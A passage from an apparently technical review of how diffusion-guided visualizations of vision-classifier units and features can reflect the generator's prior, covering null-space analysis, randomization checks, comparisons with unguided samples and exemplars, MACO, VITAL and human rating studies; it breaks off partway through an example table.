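*FeatInv* also includes a method for separating the generator's contribution from the classifier's. It weakens one group of features to a quarter of its strength, generates images with and without this change from the same seeds, and takes the typical difference over five pairs. For photographs of indigo buntings, weakening three groups of ConvNeXt features mainly affected the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches, respectively. Anything the generator draws identically in both images cancels out, but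 the difference can still include associations the generator has learned, such as leaves that disappear along with a branch.

### Changes that the class scores ignore

How much of an image can change without affecting a classifier's output? Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, examine this for the last step of classification, where most networks multiply a list of features by a fixed table of weights to get the class scores. Some changes to the features have no effect on any score. They make up the null space, and mathematically they are the changes δ for which

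W δ = 0

where W is the table of weights. ResNet50 has 2,048 features at this point but only 1,000 class scores, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. More than half of the independent ways to change the features leave every class score exactly the same.

To visualize these changes, the method translates the features into CLIP's representation of images and passes them to UnCLIP, a diffusion model that generates images from such representations. The starting noise stays fixed, so any difference between two images comes from the features. *Make it SING* compares changes of equal size in three directions: one in the approximate null space, one random, and one that strongly affects the scores. The null-space changes barely altered the scores, while the other two had clear effects. In the example images, the null-space changes preserved the general character of the class, and the others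 altered the content more noticeably.

Some null-space changes are nevertheless easy to see. The project's demonstration page, *SING* (2026), measures them as the angle between two CLIP representations and reports that they can involve colours, textures and backgrounds. In the paper's example images, changes below about 10 degrees were barely perceptible, but at larger angles an object's pose or shape could change. The size of the effect also varied between classes.

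In the ideal case, the prior determines whatever the unit does not respond to. For a class output, that includes every change in the null space. Two generators could produce images of the same class with very different backgrounds and poses, and the classifier could still give both images the same scores.

The pictures are less certain than the algebra. The translation into CLIP's representation is approximate, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. UnCLIP also has its own prior, which may add visible changes that are not in the features, and the changed features may not correspond to any real photograph. The analysis covers only the final layer and class scores. A hidden unit earlier in the network may respond strongly to a background that the final layer ignores.

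### Randomizing the classifier's weights

The most drastic replacement for a classifier is an untrained one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map after each layer. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the classifier learned. Some popular methods failed because their maps mostly traced the edges of objects whether or not the network had been trained.

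Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative, noisy maps can score very well, since noise changes whenever the network does. They also found that randomizing from the output backward preserves much of the original signal, because the early layers are still trained and their strongest responses tend to keep a large influence on the output. Even a good explanation may therefore change only partly. The result also depends on how researchers measure the similarity of two maps.

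Nobody appears to have published the full test for a diffusion-guided visualization of a hidden unit, but several experiments come close. As described earlier, *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* used a classifier with random weights, and *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* used a randomized last layer. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues visualized a network every 10,000 steps during training. The images were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy improved. The unit for "swimming trunks" initially produced images of people against a blue ocean and later showed the clothing itself. The generator was the same throughout, so the change reflects what the network had learned.

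A full test on a diffusion-guided visualization could run as follows:

1. Generate a set of images for the trained unit with fixed seeds, and an unguided set with the same seeds.
2. Randomize the vision model from the output backward, one block of layers at a time, and generate a new set after each step.
3. Adjust the guidance strength each time, because a random network may produce activations on a completely different scale. Matching how extreme the activation is among unguided samples would be fairer than matching its raw value.
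4. Repeat the whole procedure with several random sets of weights.
5. Compare the sets by their visible content as well as with a distance such as LPIPS.

An SAE trained on the original network has no clear meaning on a randomized one, so researchers studying SAE features have to decide whether to keep the old SAE or train a new one on the randomized network and visualize its features.

The prior would be dominant if the trained and randomized networks gave much the same images, but a difference could have a trivial explanation, since a random network might add artefacts or fail to guide the generator at all. The test therefore also needs a control in which the images should stay similar. For a class output, researchers could train a second classifier on the same data from a different random start. Its "lawn mower" images should resemble the original's much more closely than the randomized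 network's do. This control doesn't carry over directly to hidden units, because a unit in one network may have no counterpart in another.

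## Comparison with unguided samples and natural images

A guided image reflects both the generator and the unit. Researchers can compare it with images that reflect only one of them, rather than replacing either. An unguided sample shows what the generator produces without the unit's influence. A natural exemplar is a real image, made without the generator, that activates the unit.

Together, the two baselines suggest where each detail of a guided image came from:

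| In unguided samples? | In natural exemplars? | Likely source of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The prior |
| No | Yes | The unit, or something that often accompanies what it responds to |
| Yes | Yes | Unclear, since either could supply it |
| No | No | An artefact, or a preference of the unit that no photograph in the dataset satisfies |

Unguided samples can understate the generator's contribution. In the earlier example, one dune picture in ten contained a camel that had no effect on the unit. Unguided samples rarely show camels because they rarely show dunes, so the camels in guided images might seem to come from the unit. A fairer baseline keeps the scene the same. If we prompt the generator for dunes without involving the unit, one picture in ten still contains a camel.

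### Optimized images of single neurons

Augustin and colleagues compared guided images with unguided samples and natural images for last-layer neurons of SE-ResNet-D 152, an ImageNet classifier. For each neuron, they used CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images, to list the objects in the five training images that activated the neuron most. They then generated eight pictures of each object with Stable Diffusion and used the object with the highest mean activation as the starting prompt. From that prompt, their method optimized the generator's inputs to produce the guided images.

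For three neurons, they show two training images, two pictures made from the prompt alone and two optimized images, with these activations:

| Neuron | Prompt | Training images | Prompt alone | Optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | water | 7.95, 7.24 | 0.02, 2.12 | 17.61, 16.42 |
| 798 | water | 5.84, 5.31 | 0.81, 0.35 | 10.66, 12.83 |
| 90 | hill | 7.57, 5.89 | 0.23, 2.51 | 7.90, 15.13 |

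(One caption gives the second neuron's number as 932, but the accompanying text gives 798.)

The prompt-only pictures are unguided samples with roughly the right scene. Their low activations show that the word "water" doesn't explain the response of neurons 494 and 798, which must depend on something more specific. The optimized images all produce higher activations than the strongest training image shown for the same neuron, so the optimization had a large effect on activation. The differences between the optimized water and the prompt-only water are more informative about what the neurons respond to than the presence of water, which is poor evidence on its own.

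For 16 neurons chosen to illustrate coherent concepts, the paper also compares the mean activation of the optimized images with the highest activation in the training set. The optimized mean was higher for all 16, by a factor of 1.03 to 2.1 (median 1.65). The smallest gain was for neuron 73, whose images contain the malformed hands and feet mentioned earlier. A generator's weakness at drawing a subject may limit the activation it can reach, though one neuron is too little evidence to establish this.

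The method's starting prompt already contains information from the natural exemplars, because CogAgent chose the candidate objects based on them. If the exemplars and the optimized images both show water, the water in the optimized images may come from the prompt, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Restarting the optimization from a neutral prompt, or from one chosen for an unrelated neuron, would show whether the water still appears.

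Generated images are also harder to check when their activations are far above those of any photograph. Neuron 494's activation of 17.61 is more than twice its activation on the best training image shown. The generated image may exaggerate what the neuron responds to in photographs, or contain something that photographs lack. Zhou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by tuning each method so that its images produced about the same activation as the top four dataset images.

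In the fiddler crab experiment described earlier, Augustin and colleagues compared edited photographs with the originals, using ResNet50 as the classifier. Editing one photograph to raise the sand neuron's activation from 2.24 to 5.74 increased the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" from 0.93 to 0.99. An edit that lowered the activation to 0.02 reduced the confidence to 0.04. Because the edits were meant to preserve the crab, this is good evidence that the classifier relies heavily on the background.

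They computed heat maps for edited images of eight neurons to locate the source of the activation. For four neurons that earlier researchers had linked to backgrounds, 77% to 86% of the heat map lay outside the main object. For four neurons linked to the object itself, the figure was 31% to 50%. The editing method protects the object, so it has to raise the activation mostly through the background. This inflates both ranges, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than either range.

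### Keeping the best of many unguided samples

Comparing a guided image with a single unguided sample is somewhat unfair, because guidance optimizes for high activation and the unguided sample is random. A stricter control is to generate many unguided samples, measure the unit's activation on each, and keep the one with the highest activation. The unit then affects only which sample we keep, and no gradient reaches the generator, so this process can't add the adversarial patterns that guidance sometimes produces.

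The number of samples needed depends on how rare the relevant content is. If it appears in a share p of unguided samples, the chance of getting at least one example in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For content that appears in 1% of samples, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 300 draws. For rare content that appears in a fraction p of samples, the number is about 3/p, so content that appears once in 1,000 samples needs about 3,000 draws.

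In the sand example, dunes activate the unit most but make up only 1% of unguided samples. The highest-activating of 300 samples is a dune 95% of the time and a beach the other 5%. With ten samples, it is a beach 81% of the time and a dune 10%. Selecting from a small number of samples can therefore mislead in the same way as weak guidance.

If the selected unguided samples reach the same activation as the guided images and show the same content, the generator could have produced that content without guidance. The unit may still matter, because it determined which samples we kept. To see how much it matters, we could select samples from the same pool for an unrelated unit and compare the two sets. If the guided images reach a much higher activation, guidance has produced either rare natural content or an unnatural pattern, and we can't tell which from the activation alone.

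In the earlier strength sweep, guidance clearly outperformed selection for feature 81. The feature's mean activation on unguided samples was 0.00123. If activations are never negative, no image in a set of 2,000 with that mean could exceed about 2.5, which is well below the mean of 6.17 under the weakest guidance.

Selection becomes impractical for very rare content. In the earlier example with independent numbers, an unguided generator reached an activation of 5 about once in 3.5 million images, so a 95% chance of getting at least one such image would require more than 10 million draws. The control is practical for ordinary units, and a fair version would give both methods the same computing time. If an optimizer runs the generator 20 times to make one image, we should compare that image with the best of at least 20 unguided samples. Augustin and colleagues already generate eight pictures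 per object to choose a prompt, so they could provide a small version of this control by reporting the highest activation among them, without generating more images.

### Optimized images that exceed every photograph

Researchers compared optimized images with large sets of photographs before the field used diffusion models. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, tested XDream, a method for finding images that excite neurons in animals' brains. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so XDream uses a genetic algorithm. It shows 20 generated images to the unit, combines and mutates the input codes of those that excite it most, and repeats for 500 rounds. The generator is an older type that makes each image in one pass.

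Xiao and Kreiman used artificial networks as stand-ins for brains. For one output unit of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the optimized image reached an activation of 72.42, and the best of 1,431,167 ImageNet images reached 40.55. They call the ratio of the two, here about 1.8, the relative activation. They repeated the test on about 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, and the relative activation was above 1 for the vast majority.

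They also compared each optimized image with the best of 10,000 random photographs, the same number of images that XDream had shown to the unit. The optimized image produced the stronger activation for even more units. Searching with the generator therefore finds stronger images than picking from photographs. But because the photographs didn't come from the generator, the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the generator and how much from the search.

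An image can reach a high relative activation without showing a realistic object. For CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" unit, the photograph with the highest activation showed a loudspeaker, while the optimized image had some loudspeaker-like features but no believable object. Different random starts produced images that differed in detail but shared colours and shapes, and their activations were typically within 10% of one another. These similarities may reflect what the unit responds to, but they could also come from the generator, which was the same for all the images.

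Starting from a unit's best photographs instead of its worst did not improve the final activation in an early layer of CaffeNet, but it led to somewhat higher activations in later layers. This suggests that the choice of starting prompt could also matter for diffusion-guided images of last-layer neurons. Xiao and Kreiman measured only activation here, so the effect on content remains unknown.

### What people learn from natural and synthetic images

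An image can activate a unit strongly and still tell a viewer little about it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could use strongly activating images to predict the behavior of channels in Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

In each trial, a participant saw reference images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it very weakly. The references were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations, and had to choose the one that excited it more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

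| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 people | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment, 23 people, nine strong and nine weak images | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment, one strong image | 73% | 64% |

Participants in the first experiment did little better than chance without reference images, so the synthetic images were informative. The photographs were more informative, and participants who saw them also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average. Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing channels whose synthetic images looked especially easy to interpret.

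One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. The reply is reasonable, but participants can still predict activations well without knowing what causes them. If a channel responds to sand and its exemplars all show beaches, a participant may choose a seaside photograph because of the sea. That choice will usually be right, because sea and sand also occur together in the test photographs.

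Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested people's causal understanding more directly. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Fifty online participants did the task for each type of reference.

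Accuracy was 60% without references, 67% with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which included natural photographs. Natural images no longer had an advantage when the task was about causes, but synthetic images weren't significantly better either. Neither helped much compared with seeing the covered photographs alone, so both conveyed little about which part of a picture mattered.

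*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the original test to nine models, including newer architectures such as ConvNeXt, and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Photographs again helped people more than synthetic images. Training a model to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images substantially more useful, but photographs still helped far more. Average accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and it dropped sharply when the test photographs differed less in how strongly they activated the unit.

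*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a possible reason for the gap. For last-layer units of Inception V1, the network processed synthetic images and photographs along very different paths through most of its layers. A synthetic image may therefore excite a unit through a mechanism that rarely matters for photographs, in which case studying the image would help little in predicting how the unit responds to a photograph.

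None of these experiments used diffusion-guided images. Raters in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged such images, but they described what the images had in common instead of predicting activations. The study also did not include natural exemplars or unguided samples.

Participants might do better in the original prediction task with diffusion-guided images than with older synthetic images, because the guided images look more like the test photographs. Part of the improvement could come from the prior, which adds sea to sand and so helps participants recognize seaside photographs. A more useful experiment would separate what the unit responds to from what the prior adds, for example by asking participants to choose between photographs of sand without sea and sea without sand. It should include unguided samples among the reference images. If participants did equally well with guided and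 unguided images, they would have learned nothing about the unit from the guided ones.

### The limits of natural exemplars

Exemplars avoid the generator's influence, but they may not show which of several objects excites the unit, as with the earlier picture of a bird on a branch. Correlations peculiar to a dataset are especially easy to overlook. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and Augustin and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers label graffiti as a freight car. A viewer of that class's exemplars would see both the train and the graffiti, and probably assume that the classifier was responding to the train.

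The pool of photographs is also finite. By the same rule as for unguided samples, ImageNet's 1.3 million images have a 95% chance of including something that occurs once in about 430,000 photographs. The pool is likely to contain no examples of anything much rarer, or too few for a viewer to see a pattern. A generator can combine familiar elements in new ways, which is one reason optimized images often reach higher activations.

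The tennis feature showed the risk of looking only at extreme activations, and the usual handful of top exemplars carries the same risk. Zhou and colleagues show that reweighting the whole dataset doesn't remove this risk if the weights rise steeply with activation. If each photograph gets a weight of exp(β × activation), as in the tilted distribution, the training image of neuron 494 with an activation of 7.95 in the table above counts twice as much as the one with 7.24 at β = 1, and about 35 times as much at β = 5. As β increases further, the top photograph eventually gets almost all the weight. Showing exemplars from several levels of activation is a simple remedy.

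Top exemplars can also change while the optimized image stays much the same. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes an attack on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, that replaced all the top photographs for one channel with pictures of goldfish but hardly changed the channel's optimized image. Because the manipulation was deliberate, the result doesn't show how often exemplars and optimized images differ in ordinary networks, but it does show that neither can replace the other.

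Computing time is a weaker objection. Zhou and colleagues report 4,252 seconds for a search of ImageNet, against 96 seconds for one EnergyDPS image. But one pass through the dataset can record the activations of every feature in a layer, so the search takes a few seconds per feature or less when thousands of features share it.

### When the generator and the classifier learned from the same data

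Guided images and exemplars have different weaknesses, but agreement between them is much less convincing if the generator and the classifier learned from the same photographs. Zhou and colleagues used ImageNet to train their SAE variant and to find exemplars, and their generator had also learned from ImageNet. If sand and sea often occur together in that dataset, both kinds of image will tend to show sea, even for a unit that responds only to sand.

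Suppose four out of five sandy photographs in the dataset include sea. If a unit responds only to sand, a guided image and an exemplar will both show sea about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the unit requires both sand and sea, both will always show sea. Seeing sea in both therefore raises the odds that the unit requires sea by a factor of only about 1.6 (1/0.64). If the generator had instead learned from pictures in which only one sandy scene in ten included sea, seeing sea in both would raise the odds by a factor of 12.5 (1/(0.8 × 0.1)).

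The shared dataset also complicates comparisons between methods. EnergyDPS produced images that resembled the exemplars more closely than DiffExplainer's did. Zhou and colleagues attribute DiffExplainer's mismatch to its reliance on text inputs, but the two methods also used generators with different training data. EnergyDPS used a generator trained on the same dataset the exemplars came from, while DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a much broader collection of captioned images. This difference may account for some of EnergyDPS's closer resemblance to the exemplars. Running EnergyDPS with a generator trained on other photographs would help to separate the two explanations.

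A generated image that matches the exemplars is less likely to be an adversarial pattern or a scene unrelated to the unit. When the generated images and the exemplars disagree, at least one of the two sets gives an incomplete picture of the unit.

Training the generator and classifier on different data reduces the problem but may not remove it. Stable Diffusion and an ImageNet classifier were trained on separate collections, but both collections contain ordinary photographs in which sand often appears beside sea. In Augustin and colleagues' method, the starting prompt also brings information from ImageNet exemplars into the generator. Xiao and Kreiman found that XDream, whose generator was trained on ImageNet, could also strongly activate units in a network trained on a separate collection of scenes. High activations therefore don't require shared training data, but this result doesn't show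 whether the visible content was independent of the generator's data.

A stronger test uses images in which the usual association is broken. We could measure the unit's activation on photographs of deserts and sandpits, or cover the sea in a beach photograph and see whether the activation falls. Neither test needs a generator. Augustin and colleagues did something similar with a combination of last-layer features that earlier researchers had linked to the class "great white shark". They edited photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to increase the value of this combination. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no shark had appeared. The water must have raised the class score without a shark, unless the edit also added a pattern too faint to see. Testing the classifier on real photographs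 with similar water and no shark would settle that question.

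## Comparison with visualizations made without a learned image model

Some visualization methods optimize an image without a generator, so they avoid the associations that a diffusion model learns from photographs. For example, if the image produced this way for a unit shows both sand and sea, the sea probably reflects something the vision model has learned.

The reverse inference is weaker. If the sea is missing from the image made without a generator, the diffusion model may have added it to the guided image, or the simpler method may be unable to produce a recognizable sea. Images made without a generator are often vague, and someone who has just seen a guided image of a beach may see a sea in any patch of blue. A different person should therefore describe each image.

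### MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called MACO. It uses the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

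x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

Here r is the fixed list of average magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. Gradient ascent changes φ to raise the unit's activation.

People recognize objects mainly by phase, so an image with fixed magnitudes can still have recognizable content. Fixing the magnitudes also prevents the image from having far more fine detail than photographs do. Olah and colleagues' 2017 method also worked with waves but could change their magnitudes. When Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, the images had this excess detail, and people could not interpret them.

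A learned generator would also have produced readable images. Fel and colleagues rejected using one because they thought it was impossible to separate its contribution from that of the network under study. They also left generator-based methods out of their benchmark because such methods would inevitably score better on similarity to natural images.

In a test of MACO, 174 participants did the 2021 task of choosing between two partly covered copies of a photograph. Seeing MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no visualization, while images from the 2017 method made no significant difference. The test covered only class outputs, such as "broccoli" and "peacock". A participant who recognized broccoli in the visualization could choose the copy with the broccoli uncovered without knowing which details of the broccoli mattered to the classifier.

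### VITAL

MACO's images often repeat the same pattern across the frame. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, addressed this by matching the activations of real images instead of maximizing the unit's activation. Their method works as follows:

1. It collects 50 reference images. For a class output, these are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.
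2. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds at every position in these images. It sorts each channel's responses by size and averages the sorted lists.
3. Starting from noise, it adjusts an image until its own sorted responses match those averages.

A channel that detects eyes might respond strongly at two positions in a typical photograph. An image filled with eyes would produce strong responses at many more positions, so the matching discourages repetition. But sorting discards the positions, which may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated arrangements of objects.

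For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies each response by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's activation. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes this estimate by working backward from the unit. In one example, where the unit detected ears, an earlier channel responded strongly to the photograph's background but had little relevance to the unit, so the weighting helped keep the background out of the visualization.

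Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well images matched a class name, rate how well images of hidden units matched the units' reference patches, and describe images in their own words. In the two rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 as the other methods. A language model then measured how similar each description was to the true class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion, another method without a generator. About 95% of the descriptions of VITAL's images scored above 0.5, while the same share of descriptions for the other methods scored above about 0.25.

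In a second study, 42 people predicted which of two partly covered photographs a unit would prefer. For nine hidden units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. Görgün and colleagues report no results for people without visualizations, so the study doesn't show how much any of the methods helped. In a pilot for the MACO study, people answered 83% of the questions correctly without any visualization when the squares covering the photographs were placed in one particular way.

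### The priors of methods without a generator

MACO and VITAL each have a prior, even though neither has learned to generate images. Zhou and colleagues show this for the many methods that maximize a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ is its weight. The image that maximizes this expression also maximizes

exp(−λR(x)) × exp(a(x))

This has the form of the tilted distribution with β = 1 and exp(−λR(x)) in place of the prior. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels is equivalent to a prior that favours smooth images.

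MACO's prior excludes every image whose Fourier magnitudes differ from those of an average photograph. In an earlier example, a uniform grainy texture excited a sand unit more than any dune did. If that texture had more fine detail than an average photograph, MACO could not produce it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal some of what a network has learned.

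MACO also constrains optimization with random crops and noise. When Fel and colleagues removed both for the vision transformer FlexiViT, the images' class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but their FID also rose, from 208 to 325. MACO therefore produces more realistic images at the expense of activation, as a diffusion-guided method does.

VITAL's prior comes from its reference images. Görgün and colleagues tested their influence by adding photographs of other classes to the reference set and checking whether CLIP and ResNet50, the classifier under study, still recognized the intended class.

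| Wrong-class photographs added | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The wrong photographs changed the images enough that CLIP misclassified them much more often, but ResNet50 still assigned the intended class almost every time. ResNet50's output would therefore not have revealed the content from the wrong photographs.

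MACO is the better check on associations that a diffusion model may have added. Average magnitudes contain no information about which objects occur together, so they can't add sea to an image of sand. VITAL's reference images are photographs, so they can add this kind of association. Relevance weighting should remove some of this content, but VITAL does not normally use it for class outputs. When Görgün and colleagues tried it on "agaric", a class of mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap and lost the stem. They describe a trade-off between making the image easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the classifier's reasoning.

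### Image quality at matched activation

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen SAE features of DINOv3. DiffExplainer (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) is a text-steered method that uses Stable Diffusion to keep the images realistic. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the top four ImageNet photographs, then scored the images with the two quality metrics from their face-generator experiment.

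| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

Higher scores are better. EnergyDPS clearly leads on QualiCLIP, and on NRQM it is level with DiffExplainer and far ahead of MACO. (The paper's text describes its NRQM as close to MACO's, which is true of feature 9863 but not of the average.)

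The MACO result may not represent the published method. Zhou and colleagues expand MACO as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a procedure that changes pixels directly, without mentioning fixed magnitudes. If they ran that procedure, the table compares EnergyDPS with a less constrained method than the one Fel and colleagues designed.

Even with a perfect baseline, these scores could not show whether an image's content came from the unit or the generator. EnergyDPS beats MACO on both metrics even with a generator trained only on faces, which is unlikely to be a better guide to features for wings or tennis courts. DiffExplainer's low QualiCLIP score shows that a learned generator doesn't guarantee a high score, but cleanly drawn images still score better on these metrics, whatever the unit responds to. Matching the activations rules out images completely unrelated to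 the unit, but most of the scene may still be irrelevant to it.

Comparing the subjects of the images is more informative. Where EnergyDPS and MACO show the same subject, that subject doesn't depend on the diffusion model. But Zhou and colleagues judged the similarity by eye and did not report how many of the 100 features the two methods agreed on. They also show one neuron for which the methods gave very different images, often little more than textures. Much of the content of those images must depend on the method.

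### Blinded ratings

In a blinded study, four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated visualizations of the same 100 features. For each feature and method, a rater saw a grid of four images without the method's name or the feature's number. The rater wrote a short description of what the images had in common and scored how clearly they showed it, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

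Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the descriptions of each feature differed. They embedded the descriptions with CLIP and calculated the variance, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity scores. A lower variance means the raters described the images more similarly.

| Method | Mean human score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Variance of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.292 |
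| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.251 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score for clarity. The size of its lead is less certain, because one rater scored it only 0.13 above MACO and another scored it 2.55 above. The reported human means also don't match the averages of the individual scores in the same paper, which are 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. These averages reverse the order of MACO and DiffExplainer but leave EnergyDPS well ahead.

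The clarity scores depend partly on the unit being visualized. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images of 100 SAE features and 100 individual neurons. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. All the images were made with the same generator, so its quality can't explain the gap. The gap fits the view that SAE features respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do.

A clear image can still mislead raters. If the generator turns a sand unit's images into sharp pictures of beaches, every rater may write "beach" and give a score of 4, and all of them would be wrong about how the unit responds to a desert. DiffExplainer may be a real case of raters agreeing but being wrong about the units. Its images often showed different subjects from the exemplars, yet raters described them more consistently than MACO's and almost as consistently as EnergyDPS's.

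### Testing descriptions on new photographs

A better measure would be whether a rater's description predicts the unit's response to natural images that the rater has not seen. In the hypothetical example below, two people see visualizations of a sand unit. One writes "a beach by the sea" and the other writes "sand". A third person sees only one of the descriptions and uses it to predict the activation for each kind of photograph.

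| Photograph | Actual activation | Predicted from "a beach by the sea" | Predicted from "sand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Beach | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Open sea | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the actual activations is 0.49 for the first description and 0.96 for the second. If the test had included only beaches and forests, both descriptions would have scored 1. The test therefore needs photographs that show things separately when they usually occur together.

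Researchers already score descriptions this way, but not descriptions of diffusion-guided images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from research on language models to SAE features in vision models. They divided each photograph into 16 patches and had an AI model caption each patch. A language model read the captions and activations for five strongly activating photographs and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict the activations of patches in ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

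Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one setup, the score fell to about zero, so the method does use the content of the images. In a survey on two features, the language model's scores correlated moderately with human scores (0.62), though with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Standard measures of SAE quality, such as how accurately the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations, did not predict the score, which is a reason to measure predictive accuracy directly.

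In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran the test in the opposite direction, on models of neurons in the macaque visual system. They wrote descriptions based on natural images, generated new images from the descriptions, and measured the model neurons' responses. In visual area V4, the generated images drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. The descriptions led to effective images, but the generator may have added features that the descriptions didn't mention. For example, if a neuron that responds to sand were wrongly described as responding to beaches, an image generated from the word "beach" would contain sand and excite it, and the test would appear to confirm the description. Predicting responses to natural photographs avoids this problem.

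The studies with covered photographs come closest to applying the measure to synthetic visualizations, but their participants didn't write descriptions, and none of the visualizations came from a diffusion model. No published study appears to have tested descriptions of diffusion-guided images in this way.

Such a study could reuse the descriptions that Zhou and colleagues collected. A language model could predict each feature's activation on new photographs, once from the descriptions of its EnergyDPS images and once from those of its MACO images. Descriptions of natural exemplars would provide a third comparison, and descriptions of unguided samples would provide a baseline that uses no information from the unit. If the EnergyDPS descriptions were clearer than the MACO descriptions but predicted activations no better, the extra clarity would have come from the generator without telling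 people more about the feature.

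## Whether images of different units can be told apart

Prior dominance means that visualizing a different unit would have produced much the same image. The most direct test is to visualize many units with the same generator and see whether a person or a program can tell which images belong to which unit. If neither can tell a sand unit's images from a wing unit's, the images provide little information about either unit, however clear and realistic they are.

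### Three reasons for similar images

Images for two units can look alike for three reasons, and only the first is prior dominance:

- The generator overrides both units and draws what it would have drawn anyway.
- The units really do respond to similar things, so their images should look similar.
- One unit responds to several things and has no stable image. A unit that responds to dogs and cars may give a dog with one seed and a car with another, and its dog pictures will look like those of a unit that responds only to dogs.

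A unit that responds to many things doesn't always give varied images. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes hidden units that respond to everything from animals to automobiles. For such a unit, optimization often produced the same hybrid image from different starting points, such as a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The paper leaves open whether each unit represents a mixture of concepts, forms part of a code spread over many units, or responds to something abstract, such as curved lines in the vague shape of goggles.

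Images that blend a dog with a bathtub are rare in a diffusion model's training data, so the model would probably generate one or the other, or a dog sitting in a bathtub. A viewer might take that last image for a single concept.

### Cross-activation tables and identification tests

A cross-activation table lists how strongly each unit responds to every unit's images. Units have different activation scales, so it helps to divide each activation by the unit's activation on the photographs that excite it most. The table below shows invented values for six units, where 100 means that the images excite the unit as much as those photographs do.

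| Images made for | Sand A | Sand B | Dog | Dog-or-car | Lace | Wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand A | 100 | 85 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
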